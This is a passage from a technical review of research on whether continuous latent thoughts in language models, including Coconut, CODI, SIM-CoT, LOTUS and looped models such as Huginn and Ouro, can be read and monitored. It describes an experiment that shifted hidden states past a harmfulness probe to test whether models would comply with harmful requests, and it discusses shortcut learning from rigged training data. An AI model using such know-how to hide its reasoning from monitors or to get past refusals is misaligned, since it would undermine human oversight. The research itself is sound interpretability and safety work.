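| GPT-2 small | None | 0.4 | 1.4 | – |
| GPT-2 small | Written steps | 28.2 | 41.9 | – |
| GPT-2 small | Pause model | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 small | Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 small | Coconut, disturbed schedule | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2 small | CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 30.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written steps | 27.4 | 53.3 | – |
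| Llama 3.2 1B | Pause model | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut, disturbed schedule | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

On GPT-2, the pause model has the most readable slots and the lowest accuracy of the trained models. On Llama, CODI's slots are no more readable than those of the original base model, which can hardly do the task. Coconut with the disturbed schedule is the most accurate Llama model with thoughts, and its slots are the hardest to read.

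The averages hide an alternating pattern in CODI on GPT-2. Every other slot shows a correct result in 70 to 75 percent of problems, while the slots in between almost never do, so CODI's best slots are more readable than the pause model's. But the GPT-2 model trained only to write out steps shows a fainter version of the same alternation (51.6, 7.1, 40.6 and 10.3 percent in the first four slots), and on Llama CODI loses the regular rhythm. Both results weaken other researchers' interpretation that the alternation is a sign of CODI storing a result in one thought and computing in the next.

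The pause model on Llama may well be using the results it stores in its slots, since it drops from 26.8 to 3.9 percent without them. But finding 30 in one slot and 40 in a later one, as in Carmen's problem, doesn't show that each thought built on the last, because the control, a model that can't feed its thoughts back, produces the same kind of pattern.

### Use comes in degrees

Removing the thoughts barely changed ProsQA accuracy in any model except GPT-2 with the disturbed schedule, which lost about four points. On arithmetic, most models lost a lot of accuracy. Aswal and colleagues then tried activation patching, restoring all the thoughts from a clean run while the question stayed corrupted. On GPT-2, this recovered much of the original output for both Coconut and CODI. On Llama, it worked for CODI but recovered almost nothing for Coconut, which had the most readable slots in the study.

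They argue that "used or unused" is too crude a question, and their last intervention bears this out. For each thought position, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought over many problems, and kept the few directions that accounted for 95 percent of the gradients' total strength. Any thought h then splits into a part h_B along those directions and a remainder h_R, and the experimenters replace it with

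h′ = h_R + α h_B

Setting α to 0 deletes the sensitive part, and a large α amplifies it. In one version of the test, for Coconut on Llama and ProsQA, amplifying a single direction out of 2,048 tenfold at each position changed 93.0 percent of the answers, while amplifying a random direction changed none. Yet the model can do without these continuous thoughts entirely. With CODI on the same task, even a hundredfold amplification changed no answers.

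So a thought can change an answer even when the model doesn't need it. How much this applies to normal operation is less clear because, as Aswal and colleagues note, multiplying part of a vector by ten may produce a vector that never otherwise occurs in the network.

They had also hoped to judge from the geometry of the thoughts how much the thoughts matter, but a pattern that seemed to hold on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) failed on Llama (about 1.2 billion). On GPT-2, each of Coconut's thoughts is nearly a copy of the one before in ProsQA, where the thoughts matter little, while in arithmetic they keep changing. On Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts are almost static (copying one predicts 96.5 percent of the variance in the next), yet removing them lowers the model's score by 21 points.

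### Can one thought hold several answers?

The supposed search in Coconut is one case of *superposition*, the idea that a continuous thought can keep several candidate steps open at once. Superposition would be the main advantage of vectors over text. It would also make the vectors harder to read, because the top word from the logit lens would be only one of several things a vector represents.

Soft Thinking is the most direct way to try it, since the method feeds an explicit mixture of word embeddings back into the model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran it on Qwen2-1.5B, QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Every 50 steps, they processed the current position twice, once with the mixture and once with only its most probable token. In QwQ-32B, the hidden states from the two passes had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.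 In the Llama model, the logit lens gave nearly identical predictions for both passes from layer 20 of 80 onwards.

One reason is that the mixtures usually put nearly all their weight on one token. The weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, compared with about 0.20 for a 95-to-5 split between two tokens and 0.69 for an even split. When the weight was more spread out, it was often over punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ways of solving the problem.

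Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Qwen2-1.5B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The spread in its predictions still collapsed in the final layers, but stayed high in a copy of the network with random weights. Pretraining seems to teach a network to settle on one token, whatever the input. On a set of 500 competition problems, Soft Thinking slightly shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning but didn't improve its accuracy, which was at most 96.8 percent, against 97.1 percent with ordinary text.

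Soft Thinking is literally an exception to the claim that published readings stop at about four billion parameters, but a weak one. Researchers have examined the vectors it feeds back in place of tokens in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. However, the method never requires a model to develop an internal code of its own. Each vector is a mixture of known ingredients and is usually very close to a single token, so there is little to decode. Running the reading tools on a large open model takes little compute when nobody has to train it first. The experiments on QwQ-32B took under three hours each on four graphics processors.

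Fine-tuned Coconut gave no better evidence of superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained it on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and tracked the probability of the next correct category, wrong turns and the final answer. In a model that wrote out its steps, the next correct category was the most probable until the end, when the final answer became more probable. In Coconut, the final answer was already the most probable before the first thought and remained so. The Coconut model scored 99.0 percent with its thoughts and 96.6 percent without them. The researchers conclude that it finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the thoughts. For the 17 of 500 puzzles that it solved only with thoughts, most of the probability went to categories that were neither the answer nor a possible next step, which doesn't look like search either.

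An earlier version of the study, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, stopped there. The later version adds models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, which gave the opposite result. In a two-layer network, the thoughts gave most probability to the next correct node and a substantial share to its neighbours. The network's accuracy also depended on the thoughts, as the table (in percent) shows.

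| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Without thoughts | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

The layers are as wide as GPT-2 small's, so the two-layer model has roughly 14 million parameters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe were unsure whether superposition in models trained from scratch would extend beyond two layers. On these figures, it extends to four, and with eight layers the model produces most of its answers without the thoughts.

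Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the failure in larger models to both pretraining and excess capacity. The capacity explanation has better support, because the twelve-layer network had no pretraining and still gained nothing from its thoughts. The comparison with fine-tuned GPT-2 is harder to interpret because the training objectives differ. The model trained from scratch has to predict the i-th node on the route after i thoughts, which directly rewards tracking intermediate positions, while standard Coconut training has no such requirement. They also did not train a pause model from scratch, so the removal test shows that the small network needs its thoughts but not that it needs the recurrence.

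The result can also depend on the measurement method. Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways when they sampled it repeatedly, and measured the support for each answer after every thought. When they scored the answers in the model's usual format, one dominated from early on. But both kept substantial support until the last thought when they read the next-word probabilities in a separate probing prompt. A vector may therefore still hold some information about "no" even when the output already favors "yes".

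### Why two studies of larger models disagree

Two groups have intervened on trained continuous thoughts in models of seven to eight billion parameters and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B with Coconut, using five thoughts, and concluded that the thoughts are placeholders that carry little of the reasoning. Chang and colleagues used Coconut and CODI with six thoughts on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and concluded that the thoughts are faithful, compressed records of the reasoning.

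In their perturbation test, Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then gave the models harmful requests and shifted the hidden states just far enough for the probe to classify them as harmless, to see whether the model would comply. Shifting the written reasoning worked in 50.0 percent of cases for Llama 3 8B and 57.9 percent for Llama 2 7B, while shifting the continuous thoughts worked in 5.0 percent and 0 percent respectively. For Qwen the gap was small, at 11.9 against 9.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favours text, since a written chain normally has many more tokens to shift than the five continuous thoughts. Also, whether a request looks harmful is not a reasoning step, so a continuous thought could resist this change and still encode an intermediate result such as a sum.

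They also tested for shortcuts, using Llama 3 8B. When they rigged a multiple-choice training set so that C was correct about 75 percent of the time, the share of the Coconut model's errors that fell on C rose from roughly 30 to 70 percent. In a second experiment, every training question came with a passage hinting at the right answer. The resulting model scored close to 100 percent when test passages hinted at the right answer, 13 percent without a hint, and almost zero when they hinted at a wrong one. A Coconut model trained without hints stayed slightly above 60 percent in all three cases.

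Zhang and colleagues attribute this to latent reasoning, noting that errors in the hint experiment jumped after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), when continuous thoughts began to replace written steps. But each later epoch also added more training on rigged data. The study also lacks a matched control. It compared Coconut models only with one another, and a model trained on the same data to write out its steps might have picked up the same habits.

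Chang and colleagues base their case partly on their linear map from thoughts to written steps and partly on edits to the thoughts. Turning an early thought towards a vector associated with a correct answer changed 21.5 percent of the model's answers, and a small step in the direction that most raised the correct answer's probability changed 24.1 percent. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7 percent. Chang and colleagues don't state which of their models these figures come from.

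The two studies come closest in an experiment that gives a model the thoughts from a different problem, where their data agree but their interpretations differ. In Zhang and colleagues' four models, this swap changed between 7.8 and 23.1 percent of answers, while swapping written reasoning changed between 52.8 and 74.9 percent. Chang and colleagues found that swapping thoughts changed 2.5 percent of answers and swapping text changed 95.0 percent. They interpret their result as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because the transplanted thoughts moved the model towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.0 percent for text. Since so few answers changed, this is a slight shift at most.

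Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Swapping tests whether the content of a thought normally decides the answer, while editing towards a correct answer tests whether the slot *could* influence it. Aswal and colleagues showed that even an unnecessary thought can have that influence, so a model can be easy to steer through a vector that stores very little.

The task also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for these tests on PrOntoQA, which Coconut models can solve without their thoughts, and ran the swaps on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Chang and colleagues worked mainly with arithmetic, where thoughts tend to matter more. Li and colleagues saw the same difference between tasks in models that shared a base model and method but were trained separately for each kind of task. Deleting one thought changed 10 to 20 percent of answers or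 more in several of the arithmetic models, but mostly under 10 percent in the commonsense models. The choice of base model explains little of the difference between Zhang's and Chang's results, because both groups used Llama and Qwen models of about the same size.

None of this establishes that the larger models' thoughts record reasoning steps. The small gains from Chang and colleagues' interventions fit that view, but one percentage point on the main arithmetic benchmark is only about 13 of 1,319 problems. For Coconut on Qwen3-8B, the scores they list from tuning the interventions are identical to their reported results, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

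They also trained a small network to assign a falling "energy" to the successive vectors from question to answer. It succeeded for 99.0 percent of chains, which they take as a sign of steady progress towards a solution. But a network could learn to put vectors in order from their position alone. In Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 model with the disturbed schedule, position accounted for 99.1 percent of the variance in the thoughts on ProsQA. A useful control would be a pause model of eight billion parameters, which neither group trained. If the energy fell just as smoothly in that model, the result would not be specific to continuous thoughts, and the same is true of the linear map.

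### A new set of controls for every size

To examine two methods, Aswal and colleagues trained five kinds of model on two base models for two tasks, making 20 models in all. Adding another base model would take ten more training runs. Chang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on eight A100 processors to train their models of three and eight billion parameters, so at that rate ten runs would take ten days on the same hardware. This probably overstates the time, because a pause model can process its slots in parallel. Still, even a minimal study, with one pause model for each Coconut model, needs twice as many training runs as a reading without this control.

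Researchers can't save money by training the controls only at small scale, because the results can change with model size. In Llama 3.2 1B, unlike in GPT-2, the disturbed schedule didn't reverse the search pattern and CODI didn't alternate regularly. The logit lens found correct results in the untrained base model 30.7 percent of the time, up from 0.4 percent in GPT-2. Someone who used GPT-2 as the baseline for a Llama reading would therefore have credited training with results that the logit lens also finds in untrained Llama.

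A well-equipped university group can do the extra runs for fine-tuned models of eight billion parameters. This would be much harder for a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, because a properly matched control would need a second pretraining run on the same data, and downloading the finished weights wouldn't replace that run.

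## SIM-CoT and LOTUS: training continuous thoughts in models above one billion parameters

A large model must be trained to produce continuous thoughts before anyone can read them. Coconut and CODI work on GPT-2, but training slows down as thoughts are added, can fail outright, and brings smaller gains on larger base models. The later methods SIM-CoT (September 2025) and LOTUS (June 2026) partly fix these problems in models of up to eight billion and three billion parameters, respectively. Both train the thoughts to match written reasoning steps, which also makes the thoughts much easier to read.

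### Why thoughts have to wait for one another

When a model trains on a written solution, every token is available from the start, so the model can process the question and solution together. It predicts each solution token from the tokens before it, with the later ones masked. A 1,000-token solution therefore takes one pass through the network, the same as a six-token solution, although it requires more arithmetic. The model has to go token by token only when it generates its own text.

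Continuous thoughts are not in the training data, so the model has to compute each one before using it as an input. Six thoughts take seven passes, one for each thought and a last one to predict the answer, and 1,000 thoughts would take 1,001. Extra processors can't run these passes in parallel, because each pass needs the thought produced by the one before it.

In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) measured training time with six thoughts, comparing CODI with their own method, C-MTP, which needs only one pass. On Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 examples at a time, a training step took 822 milliseconds for CODI and 343 for C-MTP. Across two base models and two batch sizes, CODI took between 1.6 and 3.7 times as long. The difference is well below sevenfold because the model stores its work on the question after the first pass, so each later thought adds only one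 new position. These later passes leave much of the processor idle, so doubling the batch raised CODI's time on Llama by only 24 percent, while C-MTP's nearly doubled.

With six thoughts, the sequential passes slow training but hardly prevent it, even for a large model, because the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But each thought added roughly 80 milliseconds to the training step on Llama. At that rate, 1,000 thoughts would add about 80 seconds, whereas one pass over 1,000 written tokens should take a few seconds. This is a crude extrapolation, but the length is realistic, since the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B wrote 827 tokens on average when Yerram and colleagues gave it competition problems.

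### What happens at ten thoughts

Adding thoughts can also make a model much less accurate. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut on arithmetic with the usual two thoughts for each written step. Accuracy generally rose as the number of thoughts increased from two to eight. At ten, training became unstable and accuracy fell as low as 12.5 percent, below the 19.1 and 28.8 percent scored by their GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models that answer at once, without any thoughts.

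Wei and colleagues compared the vectors of a failed run with those of a run that survived at the same length. They measured the average distance between pairs of thoughts and the average distance from the thoughts to the centre of the model's word embeddings. In the surviving run, both distances were 28.3. In the failed run, the model produced ten nearly identical vectors, which were on average only 4.2 apart and had drifted to 39.4 from the centre.

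The logit lens results were consistent with this. In a working model, the top tokens included both numbers and operators such as + and −. In the failed model, they were nearly all numbers. Wei and colleagues argue that a model that has lost the operators can't work out a multi-step problem.

However, the missing operators are weak evidence for the cause, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators even in models that solved their problems well. Similar vectors don't always make a model fail either, since Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B relied on arithmetic thoughts that Aswal and colleagues found to be almost static. The collapse is real, but these measurements describe a failed model more than they explain why it failed.

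### A decoder that must write each step

Wei and colleagues blame a lack of guidance. Neither Coconut's training nor CODI's specifies which thought should hold which step. SIM-CoT adds a second network, the *auxiliary decoder*, which receives one thought and has to write out the corresponding step. The training loss becomes

L = λ₁ L(step) + λ₂ L(answer)

L(step) = −Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

Here zₖ is the thought for step k, sₖ is the text of that step, and p is the probability the decoder gives to that text. The two λs set the weight of each part.

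For Carmen's puzzles, the decoder has to write 10 × 3 = 30 from the first thought, 5 × 8 = 40 from the second and 30 + 40 = 70 from the third. For each step, it isn't given the question or the other thoughts. If all three thoughts were alike, it couldn't write three different steps, so the loss trains them to differ. When Wei and colleagues added the decoder to the ten-thought setting, the average distance between thoughts was 32.8, and training remained stable with 16 thoughts. With the decoder, Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 rose from 36.6 to 44.8 percent, above the 42.7 percent of a model that writes out its steps.

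The finished model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, but researchers can keep it to read the model's thoughts. Its output is far easier to read than a list of top tokens. In one problem about a harvest of 120 watermelons, it decoded successive thoughts as 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63, and 84 − 63 = 21, which is the answer.

It is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the decoder is itself a language model. If a thought contained only the 10, the 3 and a sign for multiplication, the decoder could compute the 30. The decoded equation would be correct, but the 30 would have come from the decoder rather than the thought.

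The decoder has the same architecture as the base model, so training involves two networks of that size. With Llama 3.2 1B and CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7 to 56.1 percent, while decoders of three and eight billion parameters lowered it to 50.4 and 50.0. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder copied from the base model may use the thoughts more easily because both start with the same internal representations.

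### Larger base models gain less

Wei and colleagues trained on four base models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the standard arithmetic test, GSM8K.

| Base model | Answers at once | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 19.1 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
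| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | – | – | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 71.7 | – | – | 61.1 | 64.1 |

CODI trails written reasoning by 0.7 points on GPT-2, 5.7 at one billion parameters and 10.7 at three billion. SIM-CoT narrows these gaps to 0.1, 2.3 and 9.2 points, but they still grow across these three models. The gap is no larger at eight billion parameters than at three billion. This may not be evidence in favor of continuous thoughts, because written reasoning gained only 0.2 points from the extra five billion parameters. A model of that size may have little left to learn from a training set of short equations.

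One study found that Coconut did worse on Llama 3.2 1B than on GPT-2, although Llama has about ten times as many parameters. Aswal and colleagues also saw a small drop, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a small rise. In all three studies, Coconut scored between 33 and 36 percent on Llama, well below the figure that Shen and colleagues reported and Yerram and colleagues repeat. Written reasoning scored 11 to 18 points higher on Llama than on GPT-2 in the same studies.

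One possible reason is that Coconut's staged training makes a larger model lose earlier abilities. Wei and colleagues cite earlier reports of this, and used only CODI at three and eight billion parameters because CODI's training keeps the model closer to its starting point. Aswal and colleagues' result with a disturbed schedule is consistent with this explanation, since the schedule seems to have preserved Llama's arithmetic without making the model rely much on the thoughts.

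### LOTUS: many positions, few rounds

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, removed the one-by-one dependence between thoughts. Their method, LOTUS, places a fixed grid of positions between the question and the answer. On the Llama models the grid has six blocks, one for each step of the solution, with 25 positions in each block. The network processes all 150 positions at once, then feeds the output at each position back into the same position and runs again. In symbols,

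h⁽⁰⁾ = f(E | Q)

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | Q), for t = 1, …, R

Here f is the whole network, Q is its stored computation for the question, E holds a learned starting vector for each position, and h⁽ᵗ⁾ holds the vectors after round t. The number of rounds, R, is normally 6. The model writes its answer from the vectors produced by the last round.

LOTUS is a hybrid that returns vectors to their own positions, as a looped model does, but loops only the grid and starts training from a model that has learned to write out its steps. A Coconut model with 150 thoughts would need 151 sequential passes, whereas LOTUS needs a few rounds regardless of the grid's width.

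The number of rounds is harder to cut. Models that Fan and colleagues trained with two, three and four rounds scored 14.6, 23.2 and 52.6 percent, compared with 68.1 for five and 70.0 for six. Six blocks cover 99 percent of the training problems, and the model writes out any steps beyond the sixth. For some tasks, such as finding whether two points in a network are connected, in theory the number of rounds can grow much more slowly than the number of steps. It is unknown whether this holds for long everyday reasoning.

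Training combines two losses:

L = L(answer) + λ L(step)

L(step) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ(Tᵢⱼ)

L(answer) is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong answer text. In the second term, Tᵢⱼ is token j of written step i, and N is the number of such tokens. The model computes the probability pᵢⱼ by passing the last-round vector at position j of block i through its own output layer. The weight λ is 0.05. For Carmen's puzzles, the first positions of block one are trained to spell out 10 × 3 = 30, those of block two 5 × 8 = 40, and those of block three 30 + 40 = 70. Positions left over at the end of a block have no target.

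On Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS solved 70.0 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 71.5 percent for written equations and 62.3 percent for CODI with SIM-CoT. On three other arithmetic tests, it averaged 63.9 percent, slightly above the 62.1 percent for written reasoning. The gap between LOTUS and written reasoning was also small on smaller models, with LOTUS 1.4 points ahead on GPT-2 and 1.1 points behind on Llama 3.2 1B.

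Fan and colleagues then trained the 3B model on solutions in full sentences, with 50 positions per block. LOTUS scored 68.13 percent and written reasoning scored 68.41, a difference well within the variation between runs. They cite a CODI score of 55.9 percent for this setting from an earlier study. LOTUS finished its reasoning in 141 milliseconds per problem, compared with 964 for written reasoning.

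This is good evidence that neither the collapse nor the widening gap is inherent in latent reasoning in models of up to three billion parameters. Much of the improvement comes from the architecture, since the same looped grid still scored 63.3 percent without the step loss, one point more than CODI with SIM-CoT.

### What the LOTUS vectors decode to

Fan and colleagues applied the logit lens to every position that had a target. The top token matched the written solution 70.9 percent of the time, and the correct token was among the top five 85.8 percent.

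In one test problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution has two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. LOTUS split the first step in two. Its first block opened with 3 + 4 = 7, its second with 16 − 7 = 9 and its third with 9 × 2 = 18. The blocks then continued with brackets, line breaks and repeated numbers.

The later blocks for the same problem contained the false equation 18 × 2 = 18, although the final answer was right. Each position makes its own prediction, so a decoded line can combine pieces of different equations. In a problem about a file download, which LOTUS got wrong, several blocks contained 140 + 20 = 120. A reader can't tell whether the model made an arithmetic error there or the logit lens joined parts of two sums. Fan and colleagues warn that a messy decoding can accompany a correct answer.

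They also looked for solutions the model had never been taught. For 341 training questions, they found a second valid route to the answer and listed the numbers that appeared only on that route. Of these numbers, 64.0 percent were among the top five tokens at one or more positions, and 15.3 percent ranked first at one or more positions. With 150 positions, some would appear by chance, but numbers taken from other questions received much lower probabilities.

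In one example, a bus driver drives two hours a day at 12 kilometres an hour for three days, then at 9 for two days. The training solution adds up the hours first. LOTUS also showed 24 and 18, the daily distances at each speed, with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.14. Both appeared towards the ends of blocks, well past the point where a short equation would stop. The step loss sets no target for these positions, so they may be the most interesting part of a LOTUS model to read.

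None of this is a causal test. The finished model does depend on the looped computation, since running it for one round instead of six cut its accuracy from 70.0 to 22.7 percent. But Fan and colleagues didn't swap vectors between problems, as Ouali and colleagues did with twin questions, and nobody has shown that changing a decoded 30 to a 60 in block one would change Carmen's total accordingly.

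### Readable because the training made it so

LOTUS gives little evidence that continuous thoughts stay readable in larger models once training is stable, because its step loss rewards exactly what the logit lens measures, which is the probability that the output layer gives to a particular word at a particular position. Finding that word there afterwards shows that training succeeded, but it says little about what a model would store without that loss.

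Fan and colleagues' comparison supports this caution. In the version trained only on answers, the top token matched the written solution at 9.4 percent of positions, yet that version still solved 63.3 percent of the problems, compared with 38.3 percent for a model that answers at once. Removing the step targets therefore eliminated most of the readability while preserving most of the accuracy. Similarly, Liang and Pan found that the readable states in their three-layer CODI model disappeared without the written steps.

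Step targets alone weren't sufficient either. A version trained on the steps without the answer loss matched just 9.1 percent of the time, which is odd because its training rewarded only those matches. Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss pushes the vectors at different positions to form one coherent solution, but this version may also have trained badly. Either way, the 70.9 percent depends on both losses.

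The 9.4 percent score may also understate what the answer-only model contains. The score counts a token only if it appears in its assigned place, and training only on answers doesn't require the model to put the 30 there. The 30 might be in another block, where a search like Dilgren and Wiegreffe's could find it, or in a form that the output layer doesn't decode as 30.

The tool used to read a model's thoughts can greatly affect how readable they appear, as a variant called LOTUS-aux shows. It uses an auxiliary decoder, as SIM-CoT does, instead of the direct step loss, and at three billion parameters it is about as accurate as LOTUS. The logit lens matched the written solution at only 12.4 percent of its positions, while the decoder, using the model's thoughts and its own earlier output, matched 64.5 percent. Someone with only the logit lens would have concluded that LOTUS-aux stores its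 steps in an almost unreadable form. A model trained only on answers has no such decoder, and researchers would need the correct steps to train one afterwards.

LOTUS also avoids much of what makes continuous thoughts hard to read. Coconut and CODI pack a solution into six vectors. The readable, accurate version of LOTUS compresses least, with 150 positions for solutions that average about 27 tokens, enough for each token to have its own vector. In effect, it drafts a written solution in parallel, as vectors. When Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS with a single position per step, accuracy fell to 49.7 percent. That drop may not be due only to denser thoughts, because the loss could then target only the first token of each step.

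### Longer and less tidy solutions

Both methods need a correct solution that divides neatly into steps. Yerram and colleagues tested what happens when the solutions look more like ordinary model output. They call CODI, Coconut and SIM-CoT *indirect supervision*, because these methods feed the model's own hidden states back to it and use the written solution only to guide those states. In *direct supervision*, the written solution supplies the thoughts.

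Their C-MTP cuts the written solution into groups of two to four tokens and averages the embeddings in each group. With groups of two, the first thought for Carmen's puzzles would be the average of the embeddings for "10" and "×". All the averages are available before training begins, so one pass is enough. The model learns to predict the tokens in the next group. On a new problem, it samples those tokens, averages their embeddings and continues from the average. These thoughts are readable by construction, like the mixtures in Soft Thinking.

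The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 1B, in percent. The first two rows use GSM8K. The third uses MATH, a set of competition problems, with correct solutions that the model wrote itself. C-MTP is the version with two tokens per thought. CODI in the last row has ten thoughts, the best of the three numbers they tried.

| Training solutions | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
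| Bare equations, about 27 tokens | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 |
| Full sentences, about 70 tokens | 53.7 | 47.8 | 44.4 | 43.5 |
| The model's own solutions, about 350 tokens | 23.8 | 9.9 | – | 7.4 |

The two kinds of training give similar accuracy on bare equations. CODI does better on full sentences, perhaps because six thoughts force it to drop the filler that C-MTP has to reproduce. Adding SIM-CoT's decoder, which helped so much on equations in Wei and colleagues' experiments, gives a lower score than plain CODI here. Both kinds of training fail on realistic solutions. The results are even worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scores 52.8 percent with written steps and 14.5 percent with the best version of CODI. Increasing the number of thoughts from ten to twenty lowered the score on both base models.

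LOTUS has passed the second of these tests in a larger model, but Fan and colleagues didn't try the third. A solution of several hundred tokens, with restatements and asides, has no obvious division into six blocks. Yerram and colleagues tested only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might perform better. Still, a model that has lost more than half its ability is a poor subject for a reading, regardless of the tools used.

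They also found a problem with the data behind most of the readings. Just 100 templates, such as "multiply two numbers, then multiply by a third", account for over half of the problems in GSM8k-Aug. When they kept some templates out of training, CODI solved only 27.1 percent of three-step problems with unfamiliar templates and 13.8 percent of four-step ones. C-MTP solved 42.9 and 24.0 percent. A readable 30 in a CODI thought may therefore depend partly on the model having trained on thousands of problems of the same type. Reading thoughts on the unfamiliar templates would show how much, and would not require a larger model than those already available.

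### The largest model that outsiders can open

The largest text-only model with trained continuous thoughts and public weights appears to be the SIM-CoT version of Llama 3.1 8B, built on CODI. The largest model in the official CODI weights from Shen and colleagues is Llama 3.2 1B. A three-billion-parameter LOTUS model, trained with CODI's extra loss, is also public. According to its Hugging Face page, *gsm-lotus-llama3b-codi*, it solves 931 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, or 70.6 percent. The page recorded 11 downloads in a month.

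For models of up to eight billion parameters, a lack of available weights doesn't explain why so few readings have been published. Running the logit lens on a trained model of that size takes one good graphics card. Few researchers seem to have examined these models' continuous thoughts, apart from Wei and colleagues, who decoded examples, and Chang and colleagues, who ran steering experiments on models they trained themselves.

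No model above eight billion parameters that uses continuous thoughts appears to be available for download. The published results give laboratories little reason to train one. With CODI and SIM-CoT, going from three to eight billion parameters added 1.8 points on GSM8K, and the larger model still scored 7.4 points below a three-billion-parameter Llama that writes out its steps.

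## Huginn and Ouro: reading looped models of 1 to 3.5 billion parameters

Laboratories now have better reasons to train looped models, because repeating layers adds depth without adding parameters. The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models of about four and eight billion on most benchmarks. Researchers have studied Ouro and an earlier looped model, Huginn, more closely than any others. The two are similar in size, but the prompt reaches their loops in different ways, and a method that works on one can fail on the other.

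### Passing on the state or re-reading the prompt

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn from three groups of layers. Two layers, called the prelude, process the prompt once. Four more, the core, run repeatedly, and a final two, the coda, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

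p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the prompt; P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda; and sᵢ is the state after loop i. The core receives e, the processed prompt, at every loop. This resembles a numerical search that starts from an arbitrary guess and corrects it against the same data at each step. During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops r at random so that the model would give a usable answer after either few or many loops. At 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers form a path 132 layers long.

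Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced, has no prelude or coda. Its whole stack of layers, M, runs four times:

h₀ = E(x)

hₜ = M(hₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, 4

Ouro receives the embeddings of the prompt, E(x), only at the start, so later loops get the prompt only through the state passed on by the loop before. Ouro's training sent this state through the output layer after every loop and penalised wrong predictions each time, whereas Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the last loop.

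Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Ouro's design a *carry loop* and Huginn's a *re-read loop*. In the question about Carmen's puzzles, Huginn's core receives the 10 minutes and the 3 crosswords again on each loop, while Ouro has to keep them in its state.

| | Huginn | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.6 billion |
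| Layers that loop | 4 of 8 | all 24 | all 48 |
| Loops in training | random, 32 on average | 8, then 4 | 8, then 4 |
| Training tokens | 0.8 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 7.7 trillion |

Looping made both models hard to train. Geiping and colleagues had enough computing time for one full run, and their first two attempts failed. In one, the state soon became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. Zhu and colleagues cut Ouro's loops from eight to four after spikes in the training loss. Parameter counts also understate how much computation such models need. Pretraining Huginn took roughly as much as pretraining an ordinary model of 32 billion parameters would have.

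Both groups published their weights, and Geiping and colleagues also released Huginn's training data, code and some intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders could record the state after any layer in any loop, run more loops than were used in training, or swap the prompt halfway through. They didn't have to train a model first, which most people who study Coconut and CODI have to do.

The releases also let researchers check Dilgren and Wiegreffe's suspicion that latent reasoning learned in pretraining would be harder to read. Huginn and Ouro both learned to use their loops in pretraining, and neither was trained with a loss that ties a particular loop to a written step.

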